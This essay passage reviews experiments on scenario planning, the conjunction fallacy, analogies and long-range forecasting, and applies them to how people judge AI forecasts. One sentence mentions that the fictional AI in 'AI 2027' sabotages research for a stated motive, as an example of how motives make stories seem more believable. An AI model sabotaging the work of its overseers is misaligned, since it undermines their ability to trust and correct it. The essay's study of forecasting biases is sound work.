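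But people also make the mistake when they see both possibilities together. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man picked at random for a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely than the first, but 58 percent chose it. When the question combined one man's heart attack with a different man's age, only 29 percent made the mistake. The students seem to have judged how well the two facts fitted together instead of how often both would be true.

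Adding a motive has a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by their probability. 23 percent ranked the finding that he had killed an employee above the finding that he was a drug addict. The share was 50 percent when the first finding also included a motive, that he wanted to stop the employee talking to the police. *AI 2027* explains why its fictional AI sabotages research, which may make the sabotage more believable to readers than it would be without a motive.

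People make this mistake much less often when the question is about numbers of people instead of percentages. A reader of an AI story could also list other ways of reaching the same ending before judging how likely the ending is. If the reader gives the story's particular path a 5 percent chance, the ending must have at least that chance, and probably a higher one.

### How a single scenario changes a plan

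In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) studied people making real plans in workshops at American transport agencies. Executives, officials and other specialists advised on investments such as roads, ports and railways for the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three or four scenarios, with a similar mix of professions in each. Participants recommended for or against each investment before seeing any scenario, after spending a morning on their assigned scenario, and after hearing about all of them.

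At a workshop for an ocean port, participants changed 71 percent of their judgements after studying one scenario. Among changes about investments that were useful in their scenario, 63 percent were in favour of the investment, compared with 47 percent of changes overall. Among changes about investments that were wasteful in the scenario, 69 percent were against. The scenario affected participants' advice for the real future even though nobody had told them it was more likely than the others. Officials who read only one story about AI may therefore drift towards policies that suit that story, even if they know it is only one possibility.

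People who were certain of a judgement beforehand changed it about half as often as the average participant. So the people most confident about AI may be the least likely to learn from a scenario that contradicts them.

### Do several scenarios make people less confident?

Supporters of scenario sets often claim that imagining contrasting futures reduces overconfidence. Schoemaker (1993) found some evidence for this. Business students forecast quantities they had chosen themselves, such as a company's market share, and gave a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they widened their ranges. He suggests that the method counters one bias, overconfidence, with another, because a vivid story makes an extreme outcome seem more plausible.

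In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), 186 participants read one scenario, two or none before making forecasts for the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made them more confident in their forecasts. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

Phadnis and colleagues point out that Schoemaker had no comparison group and that his students knew more about what they were forecasting. The two experiments may also have measured different things. Someone who learns of new dangers from a scenario can widen their range of possible values for a company's market share and still feel more confident in their central forecast because they know more about the subject. Kuhn and Sniezek did find that the number and type of scenarios affected how uncertain people were about the possible values, though conflicting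 scenarios did not lower their confidence.

In the transport workshops, average confidence barely changed. At the port, it was 81.1 percent before participants saw any scenarios and 81.4 percent after they had heard all of them, although they had changed 69 percent of their individual judgements. These changes largely cancelled out, so average confidence alone does not show the workshop's effect.

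The effect was clearer in a third workshop, where 27 participants chose between committing to specific projects and more flexible options, such as setting money aside for a type of infrastructure. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65 to 50 percent after participants considered several scenarios. Planners who want policies that work in different AI futures would welcome that change. But the workshop had no comparison group, and participants may have guessed what the organisers hoped to hear after spending a day discussing which investments were useful in every scenario. A preference for flexibility also doesn't show that the decision was better, since flexibility can be expensive.

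Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, compared scenario planning with other planning tools in an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, which is the tendency to decide differently depending on how the same facts are described. It also had a better effect on decision quality than the other tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated that quality themselves, and people may rate a decision highly because they enjoyed making it or worked hard on it.

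### When scenarios make forecasts worse

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) measured accuracy directly. They showed 68 business students the past weekly demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast demand for the next week. The researchers had generated the figures by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. Some students also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product.

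Students without scenarios missed 125 by an average of 17 units, those with mild scenarios by 24, and those with extreme ones by 23. Nearly all the students underestimated how much demand varied, and the scenarios did not correct this. The researchers think students paid attention to whichever scenario agreed with the latest figure. For example, if demand had just risen, the optimistic scenario seemed to explain why, and students discounted the other.

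The experiment was an unfavorable test of scenarios, because the ones it used contained no useful information about the next week's demand. A well-researched AI scenario might contain a good deal of useful information. But the same mechanism could easily affect readers of AI forecasts. They may take the fast scenario more seriously after an impressive new model and the slow scenario more seriously after a disappointing one, even if neither release is much evidence about the long-term trend.

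Seeing one scenario can also distort the forecasts people make from another. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports experiments in which people made more extreme forecasts from a scenario, and were more confident in them, if they had also seen the opposite scenario. An optimistic scenario should lead to the same sales forecast whether or not the forecaster has also seen a pessimistic one. Officials who read the UK government's Slow Burn and Take-Off scenarios together might similarly imagine each as more extreme than if they had read it alone.

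Philip Tetlock found another problem when he asked political experts to imagine many possible futures. Their probabilities grew until they added up to more than 100 percent (*Expert Political Judgment*, 2005). As an invented example, suppose someone gives transformative AI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2035. Asked separately about an American company, a Chinese company and an international project getting there first by then, the same person might say 12, 9 and 6 percent. Each story seems plausible on its own, but together they add up to 27 percent, even though nothing about the world has changed to justify a higher estimate.

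Considering several ideas still seems to help forecasters, as long as they keep checking that the probabilities of separate futures total no more than 100 percent. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock compared "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, with "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes forecast more accurately and were better at changing their minds. According to Collins, the book found that foxes who were surprised by events revised their beliefs by about 59 percent of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19 percent.

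People can learn to make that check. Tetlock's later forecasting project gave participants less than an hour of training a year, in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. The scenario course taught them to make the probabilities of all the options total 100 percent. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, calls the training a rare case in which teaching people to overcome their biases improved their judgement.

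### Writing down all the probabilities

In ten studies, Hu and Simmons (2019) asked people to predict the results of sports games or other participants' preferences. Those who gave a probability for every possible outcome usually became more overconfident in their predictions. Hu and Simmons had expected the exercise to reduce overconfidence. They think that it reinforced what people already believed.

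In a doctoral dissertation, Haran found that judging the likelihood of values across a wide range sometimes made people more accurate when they later gave ranges for other quantities. The exercise helped when the values that came easily to mind were all similar, perhaps because it made people consider values they would otherwise have ignored. It made no difference when a varied set of values came to mind anyway.

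These results resemble the disagreement over scenarios. Hu and Simmons measured how sure people were of a prediction, while Haran measured the ranges they gave, and an exercise can affect the two differently. For AI forecasts, Haran's result suggests that people who have only ever considered dates around 2030 would benefit most from having to put a probability on 2045 and 2070. But Hu and Simmons's result suggests that doing so may make them surer of 2030. Neither result is a reason to stop publishing probabilities, which are useful to critics and planners even if producing them doesn't make forecasters less confident.

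### Comparisons that other people choose

In Green and Armstrong's experiment, experts chose their own analogies, but most people get their comparisons for AI from a politician, a company or a newspaper. Qadri and colleagues argue that these comparisons affect which lessons from history seem relevant and which harms people think they can foresee. They don't test this claim, but it is plausible and would fit the way a single scenario shifted the transport experts' advice towards it.

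To test whether analogies change readers' views of AI, researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three versions of an article, which compare AI to electricity, to nuclear weapons or to nothing. They would then ask readers how soon they expect major effects and which laws they support. Every version would need to contain the same facts. If only the nuclear version explained how inspections work, for example, researchers couldn't tell whether the comparison or the added information had caused a difference between the groups. They would also need to ask again some weeks later, since a brief change of opinion is unlikely to affect a vote or a policy.

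### Fifty-year forecasts that nobody has scored

Most of the experiments that measured accuracy used short, familiar problems whose answers arrived quickly. Participants predicted how a pay dispute would end, the next week's demand for a phone or the date they would hand in an assignment. Kuhn and Sniezek's participants made forecasts that will not all come due until the 2040s, and the transport experts advised on investments for 30 years, so the researchers in these longer-term experiments measured confidence and preferences instead of accuracy.

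The conjunction rule applies fully to AI forecasts because it is a rule of logic that holds for every event, however distant. The results on structured analogies apply much better to some parts of an AI forecast than to others. Questions such as whether a government will take control of an AI company, or whether two rival countries will sign a treaty, involve conflicts with a handful of possible outcomes, like the ones Green and Armstrong used. Experts can recall many similar cases, sometimes from their own careers. They have no such list of cases for the arrival of AGI, and nobody has direct experience of the closest ones.

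Convergence Analysis, a research group that recommends scenario planning for AI, doubts that forecasting methods work as well for AI as they do in other fields. It cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress in which Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. The group wants planners to use scenarios to decide which questions are worth forecasting. This is a more modest use than predicting the future, so the experiments in which scenarios harmed accuracy don't count against it.

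In world politics, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, found that accuracy fell faster as forecasts extended further ahead on topics where experts had no advantage even at shorter range. AI experts did have an advantage in forecasting AI test scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. That is a mild reason to listen to their longer-range forecasts of AI's abilities, but a weaker reason to listen to their forecasts of its effects on jobs or governments, which depend on much more than AI. This inference also relies on an analogy between AI and world politics, where the variables studied change far more gradually than AI has in recent years.
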